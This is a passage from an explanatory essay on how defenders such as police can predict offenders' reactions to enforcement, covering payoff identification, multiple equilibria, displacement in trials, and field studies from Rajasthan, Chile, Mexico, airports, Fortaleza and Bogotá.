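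The idle records do rule out some values. If route 2 were worth more than 8.75, the adversary would already be using it. In general, when detection on route 1 is visibly r, the adversary prefers route 2 if its value is more than 12.5 × (1 − r). For a rate of 0.6, the dividing line is 5. Past changes in the rate can therefore narrow the range, as long as the adversary knew about them:

| Past visible rate on route 1, besides 0.30 | What the adversary did | Possible values of route 2 | Forecast for a visible 0.60 |
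|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 to 8.75 | 0.20 or 0.60 |
| 0.45 | Stayed | 0 to 6.88 | 0.20 or 0.60 |
| 0.70 | Moved | 3.75 to 8.75 | 0.20 or 0.60 |
| 0.50 | Moved | 6.25 to 8.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | Stayed | 0 to 4.38 | 0.60 |

In the last two rows, the police can forecast the reaction if they know only whether the value of route 2 is above or below 5. The forecast also requires that the adversary's tastes have not changed since the data were gathered, and that nothing else changed with the rate. If the police always tightened checks on route 1 in summer, when the sea along route 2 is calmer, they could not tell whether the adversary had moved because of the checks or the weather.

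Secret changes in the rate don't narrow the range. An adversary who doesn't know about a change stays on route 1 whatever route 2 is worth, so models A and B still produce the same records. Secret changes can also mislead an analyst who thinks they were public. Suppose the police secretly raised detection to 65% for a month and the adversary stayed on route 1. The analyst would conclude that route 2 is worth less than 4.38 and forecast a capture rate of 60% for an announced programme. If route 2 is actually worth 6, the capture rate will be 20%.

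Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, work out how much visible variation is enough in a much richer setting. They consider a firm that repeatedly decides whether to enter a market, and whose profit depends on a rival's action. The observed decisions reflect an average over what the rival might do, so a researcher has to see how the firm behaves under several different rival policies. In the police example, the adversary takes the place of the firm and the police take the place of the rival. Let M be the number of publicly visible states of the world, and K the number of separate terms needed to describe how the rival's action affects the payoff. The researcher then needs at least

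(MK − 1) / (M − 1) different rival policies, rounded up.

With two states and a rival who has two possible actions, K is 2 and the researcher needs data from three different rival policies. Without further restrictions on the payoffs, the researcher also needs two different laws for how today's actions affect tomorrow's state, but variation in those laws can't make up for too few rival policies.

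Data from enough policies to satisfy the formula may still reveal very little. Patrol rates of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 satisfy it, but no realistic sample would show how the adversary responds to such small differences. Liu and Lin point out that identifying an effect is not the same as measuring it. They show that if the policies are ten times closer together, a researcher needs about a hundred times as much data to measure the weakest effect equally well. If the payoff depends jointly on what two rivals do, the researcher needs ten thousand times as much.

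One test of this used American Airlines' decisions to serve routes where Southwest also appears. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters, so the data contain few examples of American deciding when Southwest was absent. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest on American's payoffs had an interval almost six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour. Narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information. Data on a police force that has always patrolled in much the same way would have a similar limitation.

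### Four explanations for one figure

The adversary's tastes are not the only unknown. Suppose the police announce a detection rate of 60% on route 1, where all agents used to go, and half of them move to route 2. The overall chance of capture is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. At least four explanations fit:

- Only half the agents heard the announcement, and all who heard it moved.
- All the agents heard it, but half of them value route 2 at 4 and the others at 6.
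- All the agents heard it and wanted to move, but half had no boat that could use route 2.
- Two gangs of equal size heard it, but route 2 suits only one gang at a time. Successful entry by that route is worth 6 to a gang that has it to itself and 4.5 to each gang if both use it. In equilibrium one gang moves and the other stays, but it could be either.

These explanations concern knowledge, aims, capabilities and the choice of equilibrium. They lead to different forecasts of what happens next:

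| Explanation | Chance of capture if the police make sure everybody hears | Chance of capture if the police instead raise the announced rate to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Half did not hear | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Half value route 2 less | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Half lack a boat | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Route 2 suits one gang | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The figures in both columns would be the same whether the gangs have different tastes or route 2 is crowded. To find out which explanation is right, the police could break up the gang that moved. If the remaining gang values route 2 less, it will stay on route 1 at a rate of 60%. If the other gang was keeping it off route 2, it will now move there.

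Intercepted messages may show who heard about the intervention, and a survey of boats may show who could move. Neither helps much in predicting which equilibrium will occur, since the two gangs have identical payoffs and nothing about them determines which one goes.

### Games with several equilibria

Economists face this last problem when they study which firms enter which markets. If two firms could each profit alone but not together, the theory allows either to enter, so it doesn't give a single probability for each outcome. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls such a model incomplete rather than incoherent, and proves that, under suitable conditions, the data can still determine the payoffs in a two-player game. Much of the information comes from outcomes that are never one of several equilibria, such as both firms entering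 or neither entering.

Larger games usually leave a range of possible payoffs. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, find that range without assuming anything about how firms end up in one equilibrium instead of another. For each outcome, they calculate

P(it is the only equilibrium) ≤ P(it happens) ≤ P(it is one of the equilibria).

Suppose two gangs, A and B, share a beach. Under one set of candidate payoffs, there is a 30% chance each month that the only equilibrium is for A to use the beach alone, and a further 20% chance that there are two equilibria, one with A alone and one with B alone. The share of months with only A on the beach must then be between 30% and 50%. The analyst would reject these payoffs if the recorded share were 55%, but not if it were 42%. The analyst repeats this check for every outcome and every candidate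 set of payoffs, and keeps the sets that are consistent with the data.

The set shrinks when something affects one player's payoff but not the other's. If rising costs were certain to keep gang A away, gang B would decide without a rival, and its choices would reveal its own payoffs. Ciliberto and Tamer prove that in a two-player game, enough variation of this kind for both players reduces the set to a single point.

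They applied the method to 2,742 airline markets in the United States and used the results to predict the effect of repealing the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted flights from Dallas Love airport. They predicted that the share of 93 routes with no airline would fall by 0.64, with a range of 0.62 to 0.65 across the payoffs that fitted the data. After a partial repeal in 2006, Southwest began offering one-stop or connecting services to 43 cities beyond the old limits. This agrees with the direction of the forecast but doesn't test its size.

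The narrow range also understates the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the rest of the model were correct. One measure of entry by small low-cost airlines rose by between 0.36 and 0.42 when the model allowed unobserved influences on different airlines' profits to be correlated, and by between 0.84 and 0.87 when it treated them as independent.

Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, carry this uncertainty through to the forecast. For one set of payoffs and one draw of the unobserved influences, the new game has a set of possible outcomes. Averaging over the draws gives probabilities for such sets. Repeating this for every set of payoffs that fits the data gives a range of probabilities, and a Bayesian calculation then adds the uncertainty from a finite sample. The method can handle a change in payoffs, the list of players or the type of equilibrium.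 Applied to models A and B, it would give both 0.20 and 0.60.

### Forecasts that don't need the payoffs

Some forecasts are possible even though many different payoffs fit the data. This is best understood for a single decision-maker who looks ahead. Imagine a gang that can set up on a coast, earn money there each month, and later sell its boats and leave. It values money next month at 90% of money now. These two invented sets of payoffs lead to exactly the same behaviour:

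| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of setting up | 20 | 29 |
| Earnings in each later month | 3 | 4 |
| Proceeds from leaving | 5 | 15 |
| Value of setting up and staying for good | −20 + 27 = 7 | −29 + 36 = 7 |

The higher cost in model D exactly cancels the higher earnings and resale value for every plan, including leaving early. If the police impose a flat charge of 5 on setting up, the value of setting up and staying falls to 2 in both models, so the gang still comes. If the police instead make setting up 30% more expensive, the cost rises by 6 in model C and by 8.7 in model D. The value then falls to 1 in model C, so the gang comes, but to −1.7 in model D, so it stays away.

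Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a general test. Let πₐ be the list of payoffs from action a in each state, and π_J the list for some reference action J. Past choices reveal only a relation between them,

πₐ = Aₐπ_J + bₐ,

where Aₐ depends on how the actions change the state and bₐ also depends on how often people chose each action. The list π_J remains free. Suppose a policy changes the payoffs of each action to Hₐπₐ + gₐ, where Hₐ and gₐ are known, and changes Aₐ to Ãₐ. The forecast of behaviour is independent of the unknown π_J exactly when

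HₐAₐ = ÃₐH_J for every action a.

The added amount gₐ doesn't appear in this condition, so a flat charge causes no difficulty. Multiplying one action's payoffs but not another's generally breaks the equality, as does changing how actions lead to later states.

| Change | Do past choices determine the new behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Adding an amount fixed in advance to a payoff | Yes |
| Multiplying all payoffs by the same number | Yes |
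| Removing an option | Yes, with a further condition if some states disappear too |
| Multiplying only some payoffs | Generally not |
| Changing how actions lead to later states | Generally not |
| Giving one group another group's payoffs | Only in special cases |
| Adding an option | Yes, if its payoffs are a weighted average of existing ones |

The "yes" answers assume that the analyst knows how heavily people discount the future and how the random part of their payoffs is distributed. They also concern only behaviour, and working out whether people are better or worse off requires more.

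The table helps explain the trouble with the two routes. Raising detection on route 1 from 30% to 60% multiplies that route's expected value by 4/7 and leaves route 2's unchanged, so it belongs in the row for multiplying only some payoffs. A fine of known size for using route 1, paid whether or not the police catch the agent, would be easier to analyse, but police can rarely collect such a fine from smugglers.

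Analysts often work around the missing information by setting one payoff to zero. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) warns that this is not harmless when people look ahead. Kalouptsidi and colleagues give an example from a study of American farmland, which originally set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. They rejected that assumption using data on land prices. The versions with and without it predicted the same response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, but responses in opposite directions to a higher cost of replanting, which resembles a fertiliser tax.

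Data that don't determine a single answer may still narrow the range of possible answers. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on outcomes such as average welfare, then gradually tightens them by adding mild assumptions, so the reader can see how much precision comes from each one.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017), in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, argue that forecasts can fail to be identifiable in a game even when the same kind of forecast is identifiable for a single decision-maker. For example, if a second gang also responds to the flat charge on setting up, the policy changes how the first gang's actions lead to later states. Past choices generally can't reveal how a gang would react to that kind of change.

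### Options that nobody has used

The difference between removing an option and adding one explains why new methods of evasion are so hard to predict. In the port example, agents chose the three ports with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the police close port 1. Under the logit model, a standard choice model in which the random parts of the payoffs are independent across options, the other two probabilities keep their ratio and become 0.6 and 0.4. The records already contain the comparison between ports 2 and 3. (The answer still depends on the logit assumption. If most users of port 1 live near port 3, they will probably go there.)

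The records contain no such comparison for an option that no agent has chosen. If a mountain path has always been open and nobody uses it, that at least puts an upper limit on its value. For the adversary with two routes, the path's expected value must be below 7. But the police don't know how likely they are to catch someone there, so they can't tell whether the path is attractive but dangerous or safe but inconvenient. New checks on the path would have different effects in the two cases.

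If the option is new, such as a cargo drone that came on the market last month, the records don't even set an upper limit on its value. The drone's value can be 1 in one model and 9 in another, and both models will fit every record from before it existed. The weighted-average condition in the table would help only if the drone were effectively a mixture of known routes. Otherwise the defender needs evidence from outside the records, perhaps from another country where smugglers already use drones.

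Ramiah and colleagues add that many standard algorithms for discovering causal graphs from data will fail in adversarial problems, because the variables that govern the reaction are systematically missing.

### Experiments that separate the reaction from the intervention

An experiment can create the variation that the old records lack, but the police need to randomise the checks separately from what the adversary knows about them. A trial that only compares places with and without new checks mixes the direct effect of the checks with the adversary's reaction.

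Suppose they have many similar coasts, each with its own adversary and its own pair of routes. They assign the coasts at random to three groups:

| Policy on route 1 | Chance of capture if route 2 is worth 4 | Chance of capture if route 2 is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection stays at 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Detection rises to 60% in secret | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Detection rises to 60% with an announcement | 0.60 | 0.20 |

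The secret group shows the direct effect, a gain of 0.30. The reaction is the difference between the announced and secret groups, which is zero in the first column of results and −0.40 in the second. If the police had left publicity to chance and half the adversaries in the second column had heard about the programme, the trial would have found a capture rate of 0.40. That would look like a modest success, but neither a fully secret programme nor a fully public one would achieve that rate.

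Some adversaries may not hear or believe an announced policy. If 80% do both, and none of the secret checks leak, the chance of capture when route 2 is worth 6 will be 0.28 in the announced group, which is 0.32 lower than in the secret group. Dividing −0.32 by 0.8 recovers the reaction of −0.40, provided the announcement affects captures only through what adversaries know. To make this correction, the police need a separate measure of who heard the announcement, for instance from interviews after arrests.

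The trial also has to last long enough for people to learn. Suppose each adversary on a coast with secret checks has a 20% chance of discovering them each week, and moves after discovering them. The police catch 52% in the first week but only about 23% by the twelfth, which is less than before the trial. An average over the twelve weeks would hide this change, so the results should be recorded weekly. Adversaries who know that the checks are temporary may also wait for them to end, in which case their behaviour would be a poor guide to how they would react to a permanent programme.

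Finally, the police have to measure route 2. If they watched only route 1, an adversary who moved would look the same as one who gave up. Counting arrests on route 2 is not enough, because arrests depend on how hard the police look there. They need a measure of traffic that doesn't depend on their patrols, such as radar.

### When smugglers move into the control group

Displacement causes a further problem if activity moves to other places in the trial. Most analyses of trials assume no interference, meaning that what happens in one place doesn't depend on which other places receive the treatment. Smugglers who respond to treatment in one place by moving to another violate this assumption.

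Suppose 20 harbours each have 100 smuggling runs per month. The police pick ten at random for new checks. Each of those ten loses 30 runs per month, of which 10 stop and 20 move to the harbours without new checks.

| | Runs per harbour with checks | Runs per control harbour | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| After | 70 | 120 | 1,900 |

The standard comparison, 70 runs per harbour against 120, gives an estimate of 50 runs prevented per harbour, or 500 in total. The checks actually prevent 100 in total, so the estimate is five times too large even though randomisation worked perfectly.

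Adding more control harbours removes only part of the error. With 90 control harbours, the displaced runs would spread out and each control would rise to only about 102 runs. The estimate would fall to about 32 runs per harbour, still more than three times the true figure of 10, because the comparison still counts runs that moved as runs that stopped. The trial can also understate the benefit if smugglers wrongly believe that nearby harbours have checks too, because traffic will then fall in the control group.

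A better design randomises whole regions that are too far apart for smugglers to move between, and compares total traffic in each. In the example, a region with checks at half its harbours would have 1,900 runs and an untreated region 2,000. The police could also vary the share of harbours with checks from region to region, to learn what smugglers do when fewer unchecked harbours are left, which a trial at half the harbours cannot show. If checks covered all 20 harbours, the runs that used to move might stop or stay where they were, so traffic could fall by 10 to 30 runs per harbour. But each region of 20 harbours counts as a single observation, so the trial needs many regions.

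### What recent estimators take as given

Some recent methods aim to estimate effects in strategic settings from ordinary data, without such an experiment. Since models A and B fit the same records from before the intervention, any such method must rely on its assumptions to choose between them.

A standard doubly robust estimator combines a model of who receives a treatment with a model of the outcomes, and gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Effects in Strategic Equilibrium Systems* (Xiao, 2025) adds the state of the strategic equilibrium to both models. Its central assumption is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics and the same equilibrium state, treatment is unrelated to what their outcomes would have been with or without it.

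The algorithm takes the agents' payoff functions as an input and uses them to calculate the equilibrium, so most of the difficulty is already settled before it runs. For the two routes, supplying the payoffs means specifying whether route 2 is worth 4 or 6. The payoffs can be estimated first instead, but that estimation faces the same identification problem. Even with the right payoffs, the estimator measures the effect of treatment in the current equilibrium, while the police want to know about the equilibrium after they change the policy.

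Other steps are doubtful even by the paper's own standards. The algorithm tries to find the equilibrium by maximising the sum of all the agents' payoffs, which does not always give a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoners' game, for example, it would have both prisoners cooperate. The derivation assumes no interference, yet in the simulated data each agent's outcome depends on how many others receive treatment. Xiao also says the simulations contain unrecorded factors that affect both treatment and outcomes, which the central assumption is supposed to exclude.

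The simulation results are mixed as well. When strategic interaction was weak, an ordinary doubly robust estimator had less bias than the new one: 0.676 against 0.771 at the lowest strength, and 0.683 against 0.731 at the next. Xiao describes the second result as a 7.6% improvement for the new method. At the three higher strengths, the new method did better, but by only about 2%. Its results varied much less from run to run. The largest reduction Xiao reports, 29.3%, comes from a comparison with a non-strategic version of the same estimator.

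Bynum and colleagues make the role of assumptions explicit by defining identifiability relative to a prior distribution over models. A quantity is identifiable if a computer search finds an estimator that comes within a chosen margin of error with a chosen probability when the true model is drawn from that prior. This is useful for small samples, where the usual definition gives little guidance. But if the prior gives model A a probability of 90% and model B 10%, an "estimator" that ignores the data and always answers 0.60 is right 90% of the time and would pass a test that requires 90%. A defender who uses such a method should check whether the answer changes when the prior gives model B the 90% instead.

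## What have field studies found when people react to enforcement?

When a defender can't tell from its own records how people will react, evidence from other places may help. Researchers who have followed enforcement campaigns describe four kinds of reaction: people learn where the enforcement is, switch to another place or offence, give up, or conceal what they are doing. Most of these researchers could directly measure only one or two of these reactions.

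### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

Before 2010, the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan almost never tested drivers for alcohol. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial that introduced checkpoints at 147 police stations and left another 76 as controls. Police chiefs first ranked the three best places in each area to catch drunk drivers. Researchers then told 75 stations to hold every checkpoint at the top-ranked place and 72 to rotate at random among all three. Stations held the checkpoints one to three evenings a week for one to three months.

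Banerjee and colleagues counted night-time accidents across each station's whole area, during the campaign and for 90 days afterwards. Drivers who merely changed roads would therefore still appear in the figures. The table gives the change relative to the average, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the reported standard errors:

| | Always at the best place | Rotating among three places |
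|---|---|---|
| Night accidents | −8% (−31% to +15%) | −35% (−58% to −13%) |
| Night deaths | −22% (−55% to +11%) | −36% (−75% to +4%) |

The difference between the two strategies is statistically significant for accidents (p = 0.013) but not for deaths. The abstract gives 17% and 25% as the effects of rotating checkpoints, but according to the paper's text these are averages across both strategies. Since accidents fell across the whole area when the checkpoints rotated, many drivers probably stopped driving drunk.

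The number of drunk drivers caught is evidence that drivers learned. At fixed checkpoints, the police caught about 0.10 fewer drunk drivers per night with each passing week, against an overall average of 1.3 per night. At rotating checkpoints, the weekly fall was only about 0.01.

The police held one last checkpoint after the campaign, at the second-best place in every area, to see whether drunk drivers had switched roads. In areas where checkpoints had rotated, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than in control areas. In areas where checkpoints had stayed on the first road, they caught 32% fewer, although switching would have increased the number on the second road. The 32% estimate is uncertain (0.63 fewer drivers, with a standard error of 0.48), but a version that allows the effect to fade with time gives a larger and statistically significant initial fall, which disappears after 39 days.

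Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a multi-armed bandit model, named after a gambler who has to learn which of several slot machines pays best. Each driver picks a road or stays at home, and learns how often the police check a road only by driving on it. Suppose a driver thinks that, during a crackdown, the chance of a checkpoint on a road is λ, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from n earlier trips. Meeting a checkpoint there raises the believed chance to

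(nλ + 1) / (n + 1),

and a trip without one lowers it to nλ / (n + 1). For the second road, the estimates are λ = 0.12 and n = 8.3, so one checkpoint would raise the believed chance to 0.21 and one clear trip would lower it only to 0.11. For the first and third roads, n is almost zero. A single checkpoint on the first road convinces drivers that the police are always there, while a single clear trip on the third convinces them that the police never are. In the fitted model, drivers in the fixed-checkpoint areas therefore leave the first road, stay wary of the second and return to the third.

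The evidence for this last step is weak. The trial placed no checkpoints on the third road in those areas, so the move there is a model prediction, not a direct count. The estimate of 8.3 for the second road also has a standard error of 10.

### Fish sellers in Chile

Chile bans the sale of hake every September, when the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service to randomise inspections during the 2015 ban. Vendors travel between outdoor markets in groups called circuits, and return to each market on the same days every week. The researchers assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections. Inspectors visited some of these circuits on a predictable schedule and others on an unpredictable one, and the researchers also varied the number of visits per week. A vendor caught selling hake faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings,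 and lost the fish.

Trained surveyors posed as shoppers and tried to buy hake. They asked for it even when none was on display, which allowed them to measure concealment as well as sales. The table shows the change in the chance that a stall sold hake, compared with circuits that had neither inspections nor a consumer information campaign:

| Type of enforcement | What the shoppers counted | Change in percentage points (standard error) |
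|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Fresh hake on display | −17.8 (8.2) |
| Inspections | Any hake, including hidden or "frozen" | −13.0 (8.9) |
| Predictable inspections | Any hake | −6.0 (8.3) |
| Unpredictable inspections | Any hake | −19.2 (9.4) |
| Frequent inspections | Any hake | −7.0 (9.5) |
| Less frequent inspections | Any hake | −16.2 (9.0) |

(The last four rows average over circuits with and without the information campaign.)

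Vendors' two main tricks were to keep the fish out of sight, often in a cooler, and to put it on ice and claim to have caught it in August, before the ban. Inspectors were more lenient about "frozen" hake, although many vendors admitted to the surveyors that it was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were using one of these tricks, compared with none in control markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected circuit.

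In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, extra inspections could increase sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that selling hake earns a vendor $40 a day and the fine for being caught is $200. A vendor who puts the daily chance of an inspection at 30% expects to lose 0.3 × 200 − 40 = $20 a day by selling openly, and so stops. After several more visits, the vendor puts the chance at 50%, but has noticed that inspectors miss 80% of hidden fish. If hiding the hake costs $5 a day, the vendor expects to earn 40 − 5 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 200 = $15 a day by selling it that way, and so starts again.

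The trial gives good support for unpredictable inspections, since the difference between the two schedules is statistically significant (p = 0.036). The support for inspecting less often is much weaker, because the difference between the two frequencies could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also found that vendors sold more hake in the markets on their circuit that inspectors did not visit. This looks like vendors switching markets, but the comparison is not randomised, because the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within each circuit.

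The information campaign told consumers about the ban and asked them not to buy hake. On its own, it reduced displayed hake by 13.3 percentage points and all hake by 13.1. Vendors in circuits with only this campaign did not hide or freeze any fish. Hiding fish can help vendors evade inspectors, but it does not restore consumer demand.

### Drug routes in Mexico

*Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell 2015) uses close elections because governments don't choose at random where to fight the drug trade. The National Action Party (PAN) was leading Mexico's campaign against traffickers, and its mayors were more likely to crack down. Dell studied 152 municipalities where the PAN candidate for mayor had won or lost by less than five percentage points in 2007 or 2008, and compared those the party won with those it lost. Chance events can decide such close elections, and the two groups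 had similar characteristics and trends in violence beforehand.

Municipalities that PAN narrowly won went on to have about 33 more drug-related killings per 100,000 inhabitants per year than those it narrowly lost (standard error 9.3). More than 85% of all drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing one another. The increase was largest where the dominant trafficking group bordered a rival's territory. In Dell's interpretation, crackdowns weakened the group in control and its rivals then tried to take over. A defender whose graph contained only the police and the dominant group would have missed the rivals' reaction, which was the deadliest.

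To find out where the drugs went, Dell built a model of the road network. In its simplest form, traffickers take the shortest route from drug-producing areas to the United States border or a major port that avoids every municipality where the PAN has narrowly won. Suppose the shortest route to the border is 800 kilometres long and goes through town A, and the next shortest is 830 kilometres long and goes through town B, far to the east. A crackdown in A then sends the drugs through B, while A's neighbours may see no extra traffic.

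Dell checked these routes against drug seizures in 1,869 other municipalities. When a municipality gained a predicted route, the chance of a seizure in a given month rose from 5.4% to 7.0%, and the value of the drugs seized rose by about 18%. Both estimates are significant at the 1% level. More police activity along the new routes could have produced the same result, but seizures of cocaine, which mostly travels by other routes, did not rise. Dell also repeated the analysis 1,000 times with randomly chosen crackdowns, and the real estimate was more than three standard deviations above the average estimate from those runs.

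This is the clearest evidence of switching among these studies, but the link with the value of seizures was no longer statistically significant when Dell extended the data to elections up to 2010. Seizures also don't measure what share of the drugs moved to new routes. The monthly chance of a drug-related killing rose from 4.8% to 6.2% on the new routes, but Dell roughly calculated that the violence in the places with crackdowns was about 30 times as great as the violence that spread elsewhere.

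### Metal detectors at airports

Offenders can also stay where they are and change the offence. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, assessed six policies against transnational terrorism using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, and tested whether each series shifted when a new policy began.

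After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell. But Enders and Sandler found that kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers take hostages and hold a building, increased. Counting only hijackings would therefore overstate how effective the detectors were against terrorism.

The design is weaker than a randomised trial because it had no control group without metal detectors, so another change at around the same time could have caused part of the shift. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, reports that metal detectors reduce hijackings and may push terrorists towards other attacks. It adds that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

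### Streets where crime did not move

Research on hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols on small, high-crime areas, mostly finds that crime does not move elsewhere. Carvalho and Guerra (2025) summarise two reviews in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* Braga and colleagues found in 2019 that the vast majority of studies report less crime in the hot spots and no displacement to nearby areas. Johnson, Guerette and Bowers concluded in 2014 that crime falls in the surrounding area at least as often as it moves there. Criminologists call such a fall a diffusion of benefits. A more recent study in Dallas found that violent crime in the targeted hot spots fell by an average of 11% in the first year, with no sign that it had moved.

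Carvalho and Guerra studied 3,423 police "blitzes" in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza in 2012 and 2013. In a blitz, officers block a street for five or six hours and stop around 100 vehicles, mainly to look for traffic offences. Violent crime in the area fell by 35% during an average blitz. It rose by 6% immediately afterwards, but a fall two to three days later cancelled out the rise. Carvalho and Guerra found no displacement of crime to blocks within 1.5 kilometres.

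The researchers did not randomise the blitzes. They argue that the timing was close to random because the police wanted to surprise drivers and were targeting traffic offences, but they also describe the blitzes as a response to rising violence across Fortaleza. The citywide rise is less of a problem because they compare small areas of the city and control for daily trends, though the police still chose the streets.

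The largest randomised test was in Bogotá. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled patrols, better city services such as street lighting and rubbish collection, both, or neither. They tested the consensus that such programmes reduce crime and also benefit nearby streets.

Crime on the treated streets fell only slightly, if at all, and some of it, especially property crime, moved nearby. Carvalho and Guerra estimate that about 872 crimes were displaced, counting streets within 250 metres. According to the 2021 version of *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, the confidence intervals rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2% from the two programmes.

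Violent crime may have been an exception. The 2019 version of *Place based interventions at scale* reports suggestive evidence of a 5% citywide fall in homicide and rape. Both findings can be true because these offences are a small part of all crime.

### Why the findings differ

One explanation is that some offences are easier to move than others. A trafficker can reach the same border by another road. In the Rajasthan model, before the campaign, the third road was nearly as popular with drunk drivers as the first. A fight outside a bar is harder to move, because it depends on who happens to be there. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a police presence may deter crimes of passion more easily than calculated ones.

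Some other studies fit this pattern. Carvalho and Guerra cite Lawrence Sherman's review of eighteen police crackdowns, in which the four that displaced crime all involved drug trafficking. They also cite a foot-patrol programme in Newark that reduced violence overall but displaced robberies. Banerjee and colleagues mention an exception, a trial in Jersey City's drug markets in which crime fell in the areas near the hot spots.

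A second explanation is that researchers have looked in the wrong places. Most hot-spot studies check only the immediately surrounding streets. Dell similarly checked municipalities bordering those with crackdowns in Mexico and found no significant change in seizures or violence. She found effects only when she used the road network to choose where to look.

Researchers may miss displacement even when they look in the right place, because the displaced crime spreads out. Suppose extra patrols reduce crime by 10 incidents a year on each of 100 streets, but all 1,000 crimes move to 2,000 nearby streets that usually have 50 crimes each. The total on the nearby streets rises by only 1%, from 100,000 to 101,000. Researchers who could detect only changes of 5% or more would report a success with no displacement, although total crime had not fallen. Bogotá's large trial had a better chance of detecting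 such small effects than the much smaller projects that produced many of the reassuring results.

What offenders know about enforcement also matters, and the evidence for this is stronger because two trials randomised how predictable enforcement was, which is close to randomising what offenders knew. Fixed checkpoints in Rajasthan and predictable inspections in Chile let people work out where enforcement would be, and both did worse than less predictable versions. Fortaleza's blitzes were brief and hard to anticipate, while Bogotá's extra patrols stayed on the same streets for eight months. This may help explain why crime moved in Bogotá and not in Fortaleza, but the cities and programmes also differed in many other ways.

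Uncertainty about enforcement can also produce benefits in nearby areas. Drivers in Rajasthan who met a checkpoint on the first road seem to have avoided the second because they suspected police were there too. This benefit might not last if drivers learned that the second road had no police.

Rotating enforcement is not always best. When Banerjee and colleagues changed their model so that drivers already had accurate beliefs about police strategy, the best plan was a 20-day campaign with 90% of checkpoints on the first road. The remaining 10% were enough to make the other roads risky. With the beliefs that drivers seemed to hold, the best plan lasted 100 days and put 60% of checkpoints on the other two roads.

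### What a surgical prediction would have got wrong

A surgical prediction keeps everybody's behaviour as it was in the idle system, so it rules out both deterrence and displacement. Under such a prediction, the police would still reduce offences by arresting or disarming offenders, but nobody would stay at home for fear of arrest.

| Setting | Surgical prediction | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
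| Rajasthan, fixed checkpoints | Each checkpoint keeps catching about as many drivers | Catches fell week by week |
| Rajasthan, rotating checkpoints | Accidents hardly change, since the police catch only about two drivers a night | Night accidents fell by 35% |
| Chile | The same number of visits has the same effect on any schedule | Only unpredictable visits clearly reduced sales |
| Mexico | Drug traffic elsewhere stays the same | Seizures rose along the predicted new routes |
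| Airports | Kidnappings and assassinations stay the same | Both increased |
| Bogotá | Crime on nearby streets stays the same | Property crime moved there |

A surgical prediction is too pessimistic when people give up, as they seem to have done where checkpoints rotated, and too optimistic when they switch or hide. Diffusion of benefits contradicts the prediction as much as displacement does, because in both cases behaviour changes where enforcement did not.

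Some surgical predictions were roughly right. Fixed checkpoints had no clear effect on accidents in Rajasthan, and violent crime near Fortaleza's blitzes did not rise. But the Rajasthan result is consistent with drivers switching roads, so an accurate prediction of the total doesn't prove that people did not react.

### Did anyone predict the reaction in advance?

None of these researchers published a numerical forecast of the reaction before the enforcement began and then tested it. Dell came closest to an independent test, because the model predicted trafficking routes without using the changes in seizures that Dell later checked them against. But Dell built the model after the crackdowns, when traffickers had already reacted. Enders and Sandler had a general expectation about the direction of the reaction, but not its size. As Enders describes it in the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists,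 It's All About Resources*, rational terrorists will switch to similar kinds of attack if one kind requires more resources than before.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak registered their trial before they finished collecting data, but they did not specify the tests of their learning model in advance. The Rajasthan fieldwork ended in 2011, and Banerjee (2017) added the trial to a public registry in August 2017, in an entry that already contained results. Banerjee and colleagues fitted their model to the trial data and then checked whether it reproduced the main results. It mostly did, but it implied a statistically significant fall in accidents with fixed checkpoints, which the real data do not show. The researchers acknowledge that they had no separate campaign on which to test the model.

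The Bogotá trial tested an earlier prediction that benefits would spread to nearby streets. The prediction came from a consensus among police and criminologists, not from a formal model, and it failed for crime as a whole.

A future campaign could test the Rajasthan model this way. For 20 checkpoints per station within 120 days, the model predicts that the best unannounced plan would reduce drunk driving by 67% and the best announced plan by 72%. Banerjee and colleagues considered randomising an announcement in the original trial, but decided against it because they couldn't be sure of informing every driver in time.

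## How are these models built and checked when data are scarce?

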